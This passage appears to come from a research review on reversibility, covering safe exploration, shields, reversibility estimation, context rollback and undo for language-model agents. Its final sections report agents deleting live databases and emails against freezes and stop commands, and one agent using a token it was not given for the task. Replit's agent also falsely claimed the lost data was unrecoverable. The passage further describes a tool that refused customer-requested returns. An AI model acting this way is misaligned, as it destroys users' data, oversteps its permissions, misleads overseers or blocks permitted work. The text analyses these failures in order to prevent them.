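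The algorithm then solves two decision problems in turn. The first is an ordinary MDP in which the agent receives 1 for arriving home and incurs the charges until then. Solving it gives a return policy and a lower bound v(s) on the chance of getting home from each state s. The second is a constrained MDP in which the agent maximizes an exploration bonus, but the average of v at the moment of recall, plus the charges on the way out, must be at least δ. The algorithm solves both problems by linear programming and repeats this after every step.

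In the first experiment, each square of a grid has a random height from 1 to 5. The agent can drop down any cliff but can climb only one level at a time, and it sees only the heights of the squares around it. An explorer without the safety constraint soon drops into a pit that it cannot leave. The safe explorer avoids drops with no known way back. In one example, it first judges a move unsafe, then makes it after seeing more of the map. In another example, a move east leaves a way back with probability 0.8. The safe explorer refuses the move at δ = 1 and makes it only at δ = 0.6 or below, as expected from the calculation for the gate. On randomly generated grids, the safe explorer also uncovered more of the map, because an agent stuck in a pit learns nothing more.

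The second experiment simulated a rover on a real 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, divided into 20 m squares. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. It started with rough height data from orbit and measured nearby heights more precisely as it drove. Moldovan and Abbeel scored the rover by how much it reduced the entropy, or remaining uncertainty, of its height map over 15,000 steps.

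| Safety level δ | Reduction in entropy | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| No constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

The unconstrained rover learned least because it quickly got stuck in a crater. At δ = 1, safe exploration was impossible. Among the constrained rovers, those that accepted more risk learned more, but the results come from one piece of terrain, and a rover that accepts a 30% risk of being unable to get home may have been lucky. Planning was also slow, and at δ = 0.98, 15,000 steps would take about a day of computation.

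The study tests the averaged form of single-policy return, using a fixed home state instead of the state before each action. The terrain is a static hidden state, and the rover never has to forget what it has learned about the terrain. Later work on safe exploration includes ActSafe, which *Learning to Undo* describes as learning a model of the environment and combining optimistic exploration with pessimistic safety constraints. Other researchers used shields for agents that can't see their own state.

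### Shields that check every possible state

A shield filters the actions available to a learning agent. Carr and colleagues compute theirs before the agent starts learning. They first find the winning belief supports, from which some policy is certain to reach the target and avoid the bad states. While the agent runs, a program tracks its belief support. Before each choice, the shield removes every action that could lead, after some observation, to a support that is not winning, and the agent picks freely among the rest.

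The shield doesn't push the agent toward the target. An agent that keeps trying every allowed action will eventually reach it, but this can take arbitrarily long.

Carr and colleagues tested shields in six small simulated worlds with between 37 and 5,976 states. Computing a shield took between 2 seconds and just under 3 minutes. In the smallest world, Obstacle, an agent crosses a grid of traps without knowing exactly where it started or how far each move will carry it. It observes only whether it has hit a trap or found the exit. An agent that moved at random hit a trap after about 12 steps on average, but with a shield it reached the exit after about 47 steps.

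One run in Obstacle shows the difference between averaging over states and checking each one. An unshielded learner could have been in any of several squares. It valued a move south at 784, more than any other move, although the move could end in a trap from some of those squares. It moved south twice and crashed. When it could only have been in the more dangerous squares, it valued the same move at −456. A shield would have blocked the move in both cases, because it blocks any move that could end in a trap from even one of the possible squares.

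The main comparison used REINFORCE, a standard learning algorithm, for 5,000 episodes in each of the six worlds. An agent can violate the safety requirement at most once per episode. The numbers below are averages over the six worlds.

| Agent | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
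| Shield phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

The theorem guarantees the zeros because the shield came from a correct model. The last row is more informative. When the shield is removed gradually, the agent learns to behave almost as if it still had one, whereas an agent that loses it suddenly has never had to learn which actions the shield was blocking.

Carr and colleagues also tested whether information alone could replace a shield, by giving some unshielded agents the belief support as an extra input. These agents learned faster than agents that saw only the raw observations. They still made unsafe choices, though the paper does not report their violations separately. In Obstacle, one unshielded agent even received the list of actions that a shield would have allowed, but a shielded agent with only the raw observations did much better. Without a shield, an agent that knows which actions are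 dangerous still has to learn from the rewards to avoid them.

The shield made little difference in Evade, where an agent has to reach a door before a faster robot catches it. The agent sees only nearby squares but can spend a turn scanning the whole grid. An agent moving at random reached the door about 1% of the time without a shield and 8% with one, and a trained agent improved only slightly. The shield rarely blocked anything, and when it did, the agent usually had an equally good alternative or could scan to shrink its belief support. A shield blocks risky actions regardless of how likely a collision is. Most of the actions it blocked in Evade were unlikely to cause one, so an unshielded agent that took them seldom collided with the robot.

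A shield can also reduce the agent's reward. In Refuel, a rover with noisy position and fuel readings crosses a grid with charging stations. The shield makes the rover turn around and recharge just before it could go too far to get back to a station. In episodes of about 13 steps, an unshielded rover earns more reward by taking the chance that its fuel will last. This advantage disappears in longer episodes, because the shielded rover can try again.

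Refuel comes closest to a test of reversibility, because the shield keeps the rover able to return to a station. A shield with the original state as its target would guarantee single-policy return with p = 1. The targets in these experiments were exits, doors and drop-off points, so the results support the method but do not test return to the original state.

### Dividing a shield into parts

The large number of supports limits the size of the worlds a shield can cover. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) divides a world into regions and computes a smaller shield for each. If the agent might be in several regions, each regional shield checks the part of the support that lies in its region, and the agent may take only actions that all of these shields allow.

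On the smallest version of Obstacle, the divided shield took 2 seconds to compute and the undivided one took 1. With 257 states, the divided shield took about 25 minutes and the undivided one about 105. With 401 states, the divided shield took 27 minutes, while the undivided computation had not finished after more than a day. The paper reports an overall gain in scale of two orders of magnitude, but the sizes it lists suggest a much smaller one. The largest world with an undivided shield had 10,368 states and the largest listed world with a divided one had 49,235, about a fivefold gain. The size of one other world is unknown because its full model was too large to build.

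Agents with either kind of shield never violated the safety requirement. During learning, 75% of runs with the divided shield succeeded, compared with 90% for the undivided one and 25% without a shield. After learning, 95% of runs succeeded with either shield. The violation counts for unshielded agents are identical to those from 2023, even though this study used four worlds instead of six, so they are probably not a new measurement.

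Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu prove that a divided shield keeps the agent out of bad states. Their proof does not extend to reaching the target, and the two-lever machine suggests why. Suppose a designer puts type L wiring in one region and type R in the other, and the agent has a test that is right 90% of the time. The shield for type L allows the test and the left lever, because the left lever is certain to work under that wiring. The shield for type R allows the test and the right lever. While both types remain possible, the test is the only action both shields allow, so the agent tests forever and the machine stays stopped. Each region has a winning policy but no single policy wins in both, so the division has replaced single-policy return with state-by-state return. An undivided shield would report at the outset that no policy is certain to succeed.

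### Separating information from safety

This kind of shield needs a finite list of states and a yes-or-no standard of safety. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova, 2026) covers robots that move continuously and allows a small probability of failure. The robot represents its belief with thousands of particles, each a guess about its position, and must reach a goal area without entering an unsafe one.

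Three controllers determine the robot's movement. The first proposes a movement as if the average of the particles were the true position. The second makes sure that the robot becomes less uncertain about its position. It measures uncertainty by the radius of a circle around the average position that contains the true one with, say, 99% probability. A function learned by trial and error in simulation estimates how far the robot is from shrinking this circle to the required size. Among the movements that reduce this function fast enough on average, the second controller chooses the one closest to the first controller's proposal. The third controller is a safety filter, which corrects any movement that would bring too many particles into the unsafe area.

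The safety filter has to react quickly, while gathering information takes planning. Other planners usually handle both in a single search over possible futures, which forces a compromise. In one experiment, a planner that looked ahead in one-second steps reached the goal in 90% of runs but stayed safe in only 35%. With 0.1-second steps, it reached the goal in 66% and stayed safe in 79%.

Vahs and colleagues ran each controller 100 times in two simulated worlds. In Lightdark, a robot on a line gets its best position readings right next to the unsafe area. In Antenna, a robot on a plane can measure only its distance from an antenna. A run succeeds if the robot reaches the goal and stays safe throughout.

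| Controller | Success in Lightdark | Success in Antenna |
|---|---|---|
| Steering only | 51% | 33% |
| Steering and safety filter | 51% | 5% |
| Steering and information gathering | 3% | 40% |
| All three | 99% | 95% |
| Best planner with a single search | 56% | 0% |

The middle rows show why the robot needs all three. With the safety filter but no information gathering, the robot in Antenna stayed safe in 98% of runs but almost never reached the goal, because it was too unsure of its position to pass the unsafe area. With information gathering but no filter, the robot in Lightdark always reached the goal but entered the unsafe area in 97% of runs, because it could see best there. The comparison with the single-search planners is less direct because they maximize expected reward under a limit on expected cost, which differs from the objective scored in the table.

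The layers can also conflict. In a third world, Bumper, the robot learns where it is only by bumping into walls. After one bump, its belief split into two groups of particles, and the safety filter blocked the direction the steering controller chose. The robot stood still until time ran out. Vahs and colleagues added a rule that if the robot has learned nothing for a second, it should move in the most informative direction. This freed the robot in their example, but they do not prove that the rule always works.

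The formal guarantee is much weaker than the observed results. It covers only the time between two measurements. Vahs and colleagues required 90% safety for each such interval in Bumper, where a run has up to 50 intervals. Multiplying these probabilities gives a guarantee of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, for a run of 50 intervals, although in most settings the robot stayed safe in 87% to 97% of runs. The guarantee also assumes that the particles are independent samples from the correct belief, that the filter can always find a safe movement, and that a new measurement never turns a safe belief into an unsafe one.

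The system also ran on a real platform that floats on air bearings over a smooth floor, as a stand-in for a spacecraft whose cameras have failed. It found its position by detecting impacts with the walls, using 8,000 particles and making 50 safety corrections per second. It learned its information-gathering function entirely in simulation but still reached its repair station in the reported runs, including one through a narrow corridor.

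In these experiments, the robot has to reach a new place and be sure that it is in the right area. This requirement resembles known return. An experimenter could test known return itself by making the robot's starting place the goal. If the robot began without knowing its position, each of its particles would then have to include a record of where that particle started.

### A robot that compares sensor readings

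In *Don't Do Things You Can't Undo* (2007), Kruusmaa, Gavshin and Eppendahl asked whether a robot could learn which of its actions are reversible, and whether avoiding the others would keep it out of trouble. Their robot was a cylinder about 7 cm across, with two wheels and eight proximity sensors.

Suppose the robot reads only its wheel counters. If it drives forward 10 units and back 10 units, the counters return to zero, so by this measure every movement is reversible. Now suppose it also reads a proximity sensor, and an object stands 8 units ahead. The robot drives forward 10 units, pushes the object 2 units away and backs up. The wheel counters are at zero again, but the sensor now reads 10 instead of 8, so the robot classifies the movement as irreversible, even though it was never given a definition of a collision.

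In Kruusmaa and colleagues' experiment, the robot repeatedly made a movement, tried the opposite movement and then made a random one. After each attempted reversal, it recorded how far its sensor readings were from the original ones. To judge a new movement, it looked up the most similar earlier situation in which it had made the same movement. If the reversal had failed then, it predicted a collision. The researchers compared these predictions with those of a standard learner that received a penalty for every collision. When the robot could only drive back and forth, both methods reached about 80% accuracy within 200 to 300 steps. When it could also turn, both took around 2,000 steps to level off.

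These runs measured how well the robot predicted collisions while a fixed routine chose its movements. They did not measure whether it avoided obstacles. For that, Kruusmaa and colleagues cite their own 2006 experiment, in which a robot that suppressed irreversible actions came to avoid obstacles.

The robot effectively tests whether its observations return to what they were. This test is a stand-in for known return, and the sensors limit its accuracy. A robot with only wheel counters would register a room as restored even if it had just moved the furniture. During the experiment, the wheels also sometimes got stuck on the uneven floor, which made every action look perfectly reversible because the robot had not moved. Its collision predictions became much worse until the wheels came free.

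The method also tries to undo each action only by making the opposite movement. Kruusmaa and colleagues note that a robot could sometimes drive around an object and push it back, so a failed reversal does not prove that an action is irreversible. Later researchers objected that collecting explicit pairs of actions and reversals would take too long in large environments, and looked for a signal that any record of an agent's behavior would contain.

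### Learning from the order of events

*There Is No Turning Back* (2021) uses the order of events as this signal. We can tell which of two pictures came first if a vase is whole in one and broken in the other, but not if a door is open in one and closed in the other. The method trains a neural network on pairs of observations from the same run, in shuffled order, to predict which came first. If the network predicts one order with high confidence, the change was probably hard to reverse.

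To score an action a in state s, the method takes each state s′ that may follow and estimates how often s comes after s′ when both occur in a run. The average over the possible s′ is the empirical reversibility of the action. If the agent never gets back to s, the score tends to be near 0, and if the two states alternate freely, it is near 0.5. The paper proves that

empirical reversibility ≥ ½ × probability of return under the agent's current policy

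so a very low score is reliable evidence that this agent rarely gets back. Whether another policy could do better is harder to tell. If the agent takes every action with probability at least ρ in every state, the paper shows that an action that can always be undone within K steps has a score of at least ρᴷ ÷ 2. This bound quickly becomes too small to use. In one of the paper's examples from Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the agent needs at least 17 moves to undo a push. For an agent that picks among four moves at random, the bound is then about 3 in 100 billion. No network can estimate a probability that precisely, so in practice the method depends on the agent's having tried the way back often enough.

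The paper uses the scores in two ways. One subtracts a penalty from the reward for transitions that look irreversible, and the other rejects actions that score below a threshold. In Turf, a small world where walking on the grass ruins the grass, an agent that rejected actions scoring below 0.2 learned to reach its goal and never stepped on the grass during training, though it learned more slowly. In Sokoban, where a bad push can make a level unsolvable, the penalty helped a standard learner solve all 1,000 levels in a set.

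The most striking result came from balancing a pole on a moving cart. The network learned from runs in which the cart moved at random and the pole fell after about 20 steps. In the test, the cart still moved at random, but a filter rejected any move that the network scored as too irreversible. With a well-chosen threshold, the cart seemed able to balance the pole indefinitely, in a version of the task that allows 50,000 steps. Two standard learners trained for the task balanced it for at most 1,152 and 2,801 steps. The task suits the method unusually well because its goal is to prevent an irreversible event, the pole falling.

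The agent can see the state in all of these tasks, so its belief is always certain, and state-by-state, single-policy, known and exact belief return coincide. The experiments support using temporal order to estimate reversibility, but they can't show which kind of return it would measure if the state were hidden.

### What happens if the network sees the agent's memory

An agent that cannot see the state usually needs a memory, such as its belief or a record of past observations. A designer might therefore give the network this memory along with the latest observation. The discussion below is an argument rather than an experimental result, because the network in *There Is No Turning Back* compares observations, not memories.

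If the memory is a record that only grows, the later of two moments always has the longer record, so the network can get the order right every time by comparing lengths. Every action then has a score of 0, whether the agent tests the two-lever machine, destroys it, or starts it and stops it again, so the score no longer gives any information about the world.

The problem remains when the network sees only the agent's belief, even though a belief does not have to grow. Suppose the agent starts from even odds and tests the machine twice with the 80% test, and the first report moves the belief to 0.8. The second report moves it back to 0.5 with probability 0.32. In those runs, 0.5 comes before 0.8 as often as after it. In all other runs, 0.5 comes only before 0.8. The score for the first test is therefore 0.32 ÷ 2 = 0.16. A filter with the threshold of 0.2 from Turf would forbid the test, although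 the test does not change the machine. If the test were always correct, the score would be 0, the same as for breaking a vase. Penalties based on beliefs have the same defect.

Leaving the memory out doesn't help either. If an agent knocks against a switch it can't see, its observations before and after look alike, so the network would not detect that the knock was irreversible. The robot with only wheel counters made the same mistake.

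Another untested remedy that might avoid both errors is to train the network on a simulator's true hidden state, while collecting the runs with an agent that doesn't see that state. Learning would then carry no penalty, because a test doesn't change the hidden state. Stopping a machine with unknown wiring would get a low score, because the agent that collected the data often pulled the wrong lever afterwards. The score would reflect single-policy return, averaged over the hidden states. But if that agent could see the wiring, it would always pull the right lever, and the score would reflect state-by-state return.

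### Undoing an action by resetting the simulator

*Learning to Undo* (2025) criticizes the temporal-order method for depending too much on the agent's behavior and for offering no way to repair a mistake. It replaces the network with a direct count of how often the agent returns to a state within K steps. It also adds a rollback that returns the agent to its previous state if an action turns out much worse than expected.

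In Cliff Walking, where an agent walks along the edge of a cliff, the researchers report that the method reduced falls by more than 99.8% and raised the average return, meaning total reward per episode, by 55%. In Taxi, where an agent picks up and delivers passengers, they report that it reduced illegal actions by at least 99.9%. They also removed parts of the method one at a time and found that the rollback accounted for most of the improvement.

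But the algorithm, not the agent, performs the rollback by setting the state back to its previous value, with no penalty and no chance of failure, so every action is reversible by assumption. The results show that a learner benefits from being able to take back bad moves, which is useful to know for training in a simulator or for software that supports snapshots. They aren't evidence that an agent can find or recognize a way back on its own. The return count is more relevant, but the agent sees the state in both tasks.

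### When the model is wrong

A simulation usually runs on the same model that was used to compute the agent's safety method. If a theorem guarantees zero violations under that model, then observing zero violations in the simulation confirms that the software works, but does not test whether the model fits a real machine.

In the two-lever machine, a shield can fail because its model omits a single possibility. Suppose a designer believes that the test for the wiring is infallible and computes a shield accordingly, but the test is actually wrong 10% of the time. After one report of "L", the program removes type R from the support, and the shield allows the left lever. The agent then destroys the machine in 10% of cases, each time with an action that the shield classified as safe. A shield that allowed for wrong reports would have blocked both levers. In a simulation with an infallible test,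 the agent would never destroy the machine under the first shield.

Including transitions that never happen in reality does less harm than leaving out real ones. Carr and colleagues prove that a shield remains valid despite such extra transitions if it only has to keep the agent out of bad states. A cautious designer can therefore add every transition that seems remotely possible, but each one makes the belief supports larger and leaves the agent with fewer allowed actions, until it may have none. And if the agent must also reach a target, the shield may allow an action because the model includes a way back that does not exist.

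Physical robots reveal errors that nobody thought to simulate. Kruusmaa and colleagues had not planned for wheels that stick. The floating platform's air bearings got stuck near parts of the border, so Vahs and colleagues let the robot find its position only from the other walls. They also supplied its velocity from a motion-capture system, which a spacecraft with failed cameras would not have, and added artificial noise. The simulated Mars rover could get stuck only because of a slope, but a real one can also sink into soft sand on level ground.

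A harder test would compute the safety method from one model and run the agent in another that includes transitions the first lacks. The experimenter could then measure how quickly violations increase with the number of missing transitions, and whether the agent detects when its observations no longer fit any state it considers possible. At that point its support is empty, which shows that its model is wrong. In the example with the faulty test, a single wrong report does not empty the support, so the agent detects the error only when the machine breaks.

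## Tests and incidents with software agents

A designer can delete part of the memory of an agent built on a language model. At each step the model works from its context, a text that holds the user's request, the agent's earlier actions and their results. If a program deletes the last ten entries, the model continues as if those steps had never happened. The earlier proofs rule out such deletion because they assume perfect memory, so their upper limit on regaining an earlier belief doesn't apply here.

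*Revisable by Design* builds a theory on this possibility. Truncating the context always rolls back what the paper calls the agent's epistemic state, but whether the world can be rolled back depends on what the agent did. The theory therefore sorts actions into four classes:

| Class | Effect on the world | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | None | Reading a file, querying a database |
| Reversible | Another action undoes it exactly | Creating a file, setting a flag |
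| Compensable | No exact inverse, but a further action leads to an acceptable state | Sending an email (send a correction), booking a ticket (cancel for a fee) |
| Irreversible | No compensation, or only at a prohibitive cost | A settled payment, deleting the only copy of some data |

The classes describe tools, but whether an action can be undone also depends on the state in which the agent takes it. Unsetting a flag reverses setting it only if the flag was off before. If the flag was already on, setting it changed nothing, and unsetting it would leave the flag in a different state from the original. Setting the flag is therefore reversible in the table's sense only if the agent knows the flag's earlier value or something has recorded it.

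### Rolling back to the earliest conflict

The theory is about users who change their minds while the agent is working. When a new instruction arrives, the algorithm takes three steps:

1. It looks for the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instruction. A language model judges whether each action conflicts.
2. It undoes or compensates for that action and everything after it.
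3. It cuts the context back to just before that action and plans again.

Suppose an agent has searched for venues, drafted a budget and emailed a proposal for an indoor dinner, and the user now wants an outdoor barbecue. The email is the earliest step that conflicts with the new request. The agent sends a correction, keeps its searches and budget, and replans the rest.

*Revisable by Design* proves that cutting here throws away the least work, if cutting further back always throws away more and only compensable or irreversible actions can conflict with the new instruction. A later cut would leave the conflict in place. But the rule also cancels later actions that suit both plans, such as a hotel booking for the same night. The published procedure also undoes actions in the order the agent took them, which fails when a later action depends on an earlier one. For example, an agent that created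 a folder and put a file in it has to remove the file before it deletes the folder. Eiter and colleagues' reverse plans avoid this problem by working backwards from the last action.

The paper tests the algorithm on StreamBench, a set of simulated office tasks with 12 to 15 steps each. The user's change arrives just after the agent's first compensable or irreversible action and contradicts it. A second language model scores the outcome from 1 to 5. Each method had 144 runs in the main experiment, which used DeepSeek-V3 as the agent.

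| Method | Quality | Finished steps thrown away |
|---|---|---|
| Know about the change from the start | 3.79 | 0 |
| Roll back to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 |
| Accept the change but undo nothing | 2.78 | 0 |
| Ignore the change | 1.99 | 0 |

Rolling back did about as well as restarting and wasted roughly a fifteenth as many steps. The test's design explains much of that ratio, because the change always comes right after the action it contradicts and there is rarely more than one action to undo. The researchers also varied the timing, using a scripted stand-in for the language model. When the change came after all the consequential actions, rolling back wasted 2.10 steps and restarting wasted 7.67.

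The evidence that rolling back improves the result is weaker. Rolling back outscored undoing nothing largely on instructions that tightened a limit, such as a cap on the budget, where it scored 2.72 against 1.92. For instructions that only added something, undoing nothing did just as well. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the agent, rolling back scored 2.07 and ignoring the user altogether scored 2.08.

The paper's central claim, that an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility, follows almost directly from the definitions, because if nothing can compensate for an action, no algorithm can. In the experiment, the gap between rolling back and knowing about the change from the start was 0.19 points when every tool was harmless or reversible, and between 0.44 and 0.77 points when some tools were neither. The gap did not grow steadily as the share of those tools increased.

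### An old belief about a changed world

Truncating an agent's context restores its earlier belief but doesn't change the world. Suppose an agent books a flight, and a program then cuts its context back to before the booking. The agent again believes that it has no ticket, which is now false, so it may book a second seat. An agent that updated strictly by Bayes' rule could never correct this belief, because it would assign probability zero to the true state. A language model would probably accept evidence of the booking if it saw any, but it has no reason to look for it.

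To guard against this, the algorithm in *Revisable by Design* cancels the booking before it cuts the context, then gives the planner a description of the current world along with the shortened context. The order matters because the deleted part may hold the only record of the booking number. The resulting belief differs slightly from the old one. If the cancellation cost 50, for example, the new belief has to include the fact that the agent has 50 less to spend.

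The guard depends on an accurate description of the world. StreamBench simulates its tools, so the program can list all their effects. A real airline might accept a booking but fail to deliver the confirmation, and then neither the context nor the description would mention the ticket unless the agent asked the airline. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) describes ACRFence, a system that records irreversible effects and uses the record to limit what an agent may retry after restarting from a checkpoint. Such a record must be stored outside the memory that the restart resets.

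Cutting an agent's context can also remove something the agent still needs. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta AI, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she said so. Her inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which a program shortens a context that has grown too long. In a post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Yue wrote that during compaction the agent "lost my original instruction". According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, the agent tried to delete emails despite repeated commands to stop. The lost instruction is Yue's own explanation, and it would not explain why the agent ignored the commands to stop. Forgetting has no value in itself for an agent that reasons well, so a designer should cut only what is out of date or takes up needed space.

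### What truncation leaves in place

Developers can always roll back an agent's context, but this rarely removes everything the agent has learned. Many agents save notes that later sessions can search. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) points out that deleting such a note usually removes only one copy. Summaries written from it survive, as do embeddings, the lists of numbers that a search program uses to find related text. The agent may then recover the deleted fact from a summary. If a developer has trained the model on a transcript, shortening the transcript does not change the trained weights. People who have read the agent's messages also still know their contents.

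Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found that only 27 offer any form of rollback, whereas 269 deal with retrieving stored information. The count of 27 uses a broad definition of rollback that includes reverting a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished task and undoing an effect on the outside world, which is the rarest of the three. The survey covers research and not commercial products, many of which have some form of backup.

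### Three conditions for putting the world back

Waghmare and Sufi ask what an exact restoration of the world would take. They give three conditions:

- A full record of the earlier state exists, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
- The agent can write that state back with the rights it already has, without anyone's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

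The first condition solves the problem of knowing what to restore. Overwriting a file merges different original states into one, but if a program copies the old file first, those states stay distinct because the copies differ. The program can then restore the file without the agent ever seeing its contents. Saving the earlier state therefore serves the same purpose as looking into the box before shaking it, but doesn't require the agent to learn what that state was.

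The third condition has no counterpart in the five definitions of return unless the hidden state includes what other people know. If it does, sending a message changes a part of the state that no tool can reach. Deleting the message restores the server but can't make the reader unlearn a fixed fact. Waghmare and Sufi therefore class any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message. They make an exception for changes that incidentally send a notification, which they class by the change alone, and they admit that the boundary needs clearer guidance.

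What an agent has read can affect whether a call discloses anything. A request to an unknown website is harmless at the start of a session, but after the agent has opened a private file, the request may carry the file's contents. Waghmare and Sufi's guard treats every call that can send data out as irreversible once the agent has read data, unless the destination is on an approved list. In recorded runs of agents under attack, the guard would have paused all 29 harmful actions they could identify, compared with 18 for a rule that pauses at every write. It would also have asked for approval nine more times in 1,209 harmless runs. The 11 harmful actions that only the guard would have paused all depend on counting a visit to a web page as a possible leak. Because the test replayed recorded runs, it could not measure what the agents would have done after a pause.

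### How well people agree on the classes

Waghmare and Sufi also rated 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to language models. Their scale runs from R0 to R4:

| Class | Tools |
|---|---|
| R0, no effect | 333 |
| R1, restorable | 31 |
| R2, compensable | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover without a person or an outside process | 39 |
| R4, irreversible | 115 |

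More than half of the 203 tools that change anything are in the irreversible class. The researchers wrote and audited these draft labels with the help of AI, and the labels do not measure how often agents use each tool.

Sufi, one of the two authors, then rated 148 of the tools, approving most of the ratings in batches after an AI had proposed them. The ratings matched the registry's for 75 tools, or 50.7%. This figure can't be read as an accuracy rate because the sample included every restorable and compensable tool but only a tenth of those with no effect, which weighted it toward difficult cases. Sufi put 67 tools in a higher class than the registry did and only six in a lower one. Sufi rated just two tools as restorable, although the sample contained all 31 listed as restorable in the registry. Some of the differences came from assumptions about the second and third conditions, which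 concern who may carry out the recovery and whether outsiders might have seen the change, so two people can know exactly what a tool does and still disagree about whether its effects can be undone.

### Recovery when someone else has acted

In Waghmare and Sufi's file experiments, an agent edits a text file, another person may edit it afterwards, and a program then tries to undo the agent's edit. The program has a copy of the original and follows one of three rules. The outcomes were the same for all four kinds of text file tested.

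| Later edit by the other person | Always put the old copy back | Put it back only if the file is unchanged since the agent's edit | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| In another paragraph | Later edit lost | Nothing undone | Agent's edit removed, later edit kept |
| On the same line | Later edit lost | Nothing undone | Nothing undone |

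The first rule always restores the original state, which satisfies the definitions of return based on the hidden state, but it destroys the other person's work. Those definitions suit cases where only the agent acts. When others act too, a better target is the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing, which Krakovna and colleagues also prefer as the baseline for side-effect penalties. The merge is meant to produce that state, and it stops if it can't compute it.

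The same problem appeared in Git, a program that stores successive versions of files as commits. The registry lists committing as restorable because a command called a soft reset undoes it. This worked after an ordinary commit. But if a colleague had since made another commit, the command removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's. If the agent had committed in the middle of merging two branches, the command restored the files but lost the markers that show a merge is under way.

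In SQLite, a small database program, an agent could create a table and then delete it. With automatic row numbering, this left an empty internal table behind. If someone had added a row in the meantime, deleting the table erased that row, and the database then looked exactly as it had before the agent began. Comparing readings before and after, as Kruusmaa and colleagues do, would have indicated a perfect reversal.

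In another test, reversibility depended on a hidden state. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text and tried to recover it. Reopening the tab restored text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and none of the three restored text in a rich editor. If the page saved every keystroke locally, the text returned in all three. An agent that sees only the words on the page can't tell which case it is in, but it could find out before closing the tab. The researchers chose these cases to probe particular claims about recovery, so the frequency of these failures in everyday use is unknown.

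### Searching for an undo before each call

Another approach is to look for a way back each time the agent is about to act. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, use a hand-written table of which tool reverses which, under what condition and at what loss. For each proposed action that changes data, a program looks up an inverse and gives it a score:

- An exact inverse scores w, the table author's confidence in the entry.
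- An inverse that needs some condition scores w if the condition holds now, and 0 otherwise.
- A partial remedy scores w × (1 − loss).
- An action that uses something up for good, or has an effect outside the system, scores 0.

A sequence of inverses gets the score of its weakest step, and the program refuses calls that score below 0.80. With w = 0.95, for example, a remedy that loses a tenth of the value scores 0.855 and passes, while one that loses a fifth scores 0.76 and fails. The score is not a probability of recovery. Five steps that score 0.9 each have a combined score of 0.9, but if each had an independent 90% chance of working, all five would work only 59% of the time.

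Kang and colleagues tried this with six language models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. The average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on the airline tasks, but five did worse on the shop tasks, by as much as 0.24. In the shop, the program often refused returns and exchanges because of their outside effects, although a customer may have asked for them.

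Kang and colleagues also ran the airline test with a version that accepted only exact inverses. The airline table contains none, so this version refused nearly every change to a booking. It gained 0.087, while the full version gained 0.080 in its own comparison run. The experiments therefore give no evidence that searching for an undo works better than refusing almost everything. The program also never carried out the inverses it found, so whether they would work remained untested.

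### When agents misjudge the way back

In July 2025 an agent made by the software company Replit wrongly told Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software businesses, that his data was permanently lost. Lemkin had been using the agent to build an application. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, during a freeze that was supposed to prevent any changes. It then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) quotes his post of July 19: "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." The agent had also said that there were no automatic backups, which was wrong too, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. The outlets agree that Lemkin recovered the data but differ on how, and their accounts rest largely on his own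 posts.

Unlike the agent at the two levers, Replit's agent wrongly ruled out recovering the data. A user who believed it might have given up or started rebuilding the data by hand. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a statement.

Replit's rollback also differs from truncation. According to its documentation, as quoted by The Stack, a rollback covers both database changes and the AI's conversation context. Because the world and the agent's belief are restored together, the agent isn't left with an outdated belief. But it also forgets its mistake and may repeat it unless the user warns it.

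According to Lemkin's company, SaaStr, Replit's agent must now have access to Replit's internal documentation so that it can suggest a rollback itself. To determine whether a deletion can be undone, the agent must still establish which database it deleted from and when. Replit's *Data recovery* page gives one method for development databases and another for live ones, and on the Core plan the history of a live database goes back only seven days.

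In April 2026 an agent running on Claude deleted the live data of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The agent had been working on a test system when it found an access token in an unrelated file. When asked why, it replied "I guessed instead of verifying", according to eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’*. The agent also said it had not checked whether the test and live systems shared the storage it deleted.

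Abdelwahab, writing for the hosting company Railway, explained in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that deletion worked differently depending on how it was requested. Someone who clicked "delete" on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion. The agent sent its command directly to Railway's servers, where deletion was immediate and final. The backups also appeared to be gone, but Railway kept others offsite and recovered the data. By Waghmare and Sufi's second condition, the deletion was not restorable, because neither the agent nor the customer could reverse it without Railway's help. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both routes, so the deletion is reversible whether or not the agent knows about the delay.

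The Gemini CLI assistant made the opposite mistake to Replit's agent. It treated its move commands as safe and called the result an "irreversible failure" (as quoted in the AI Incident Database) only after the damage was done. The two cases show that agents can misjudge reversibility in both directions, and that a company can sometimes remove the danger by changing the tool instead of the agent.

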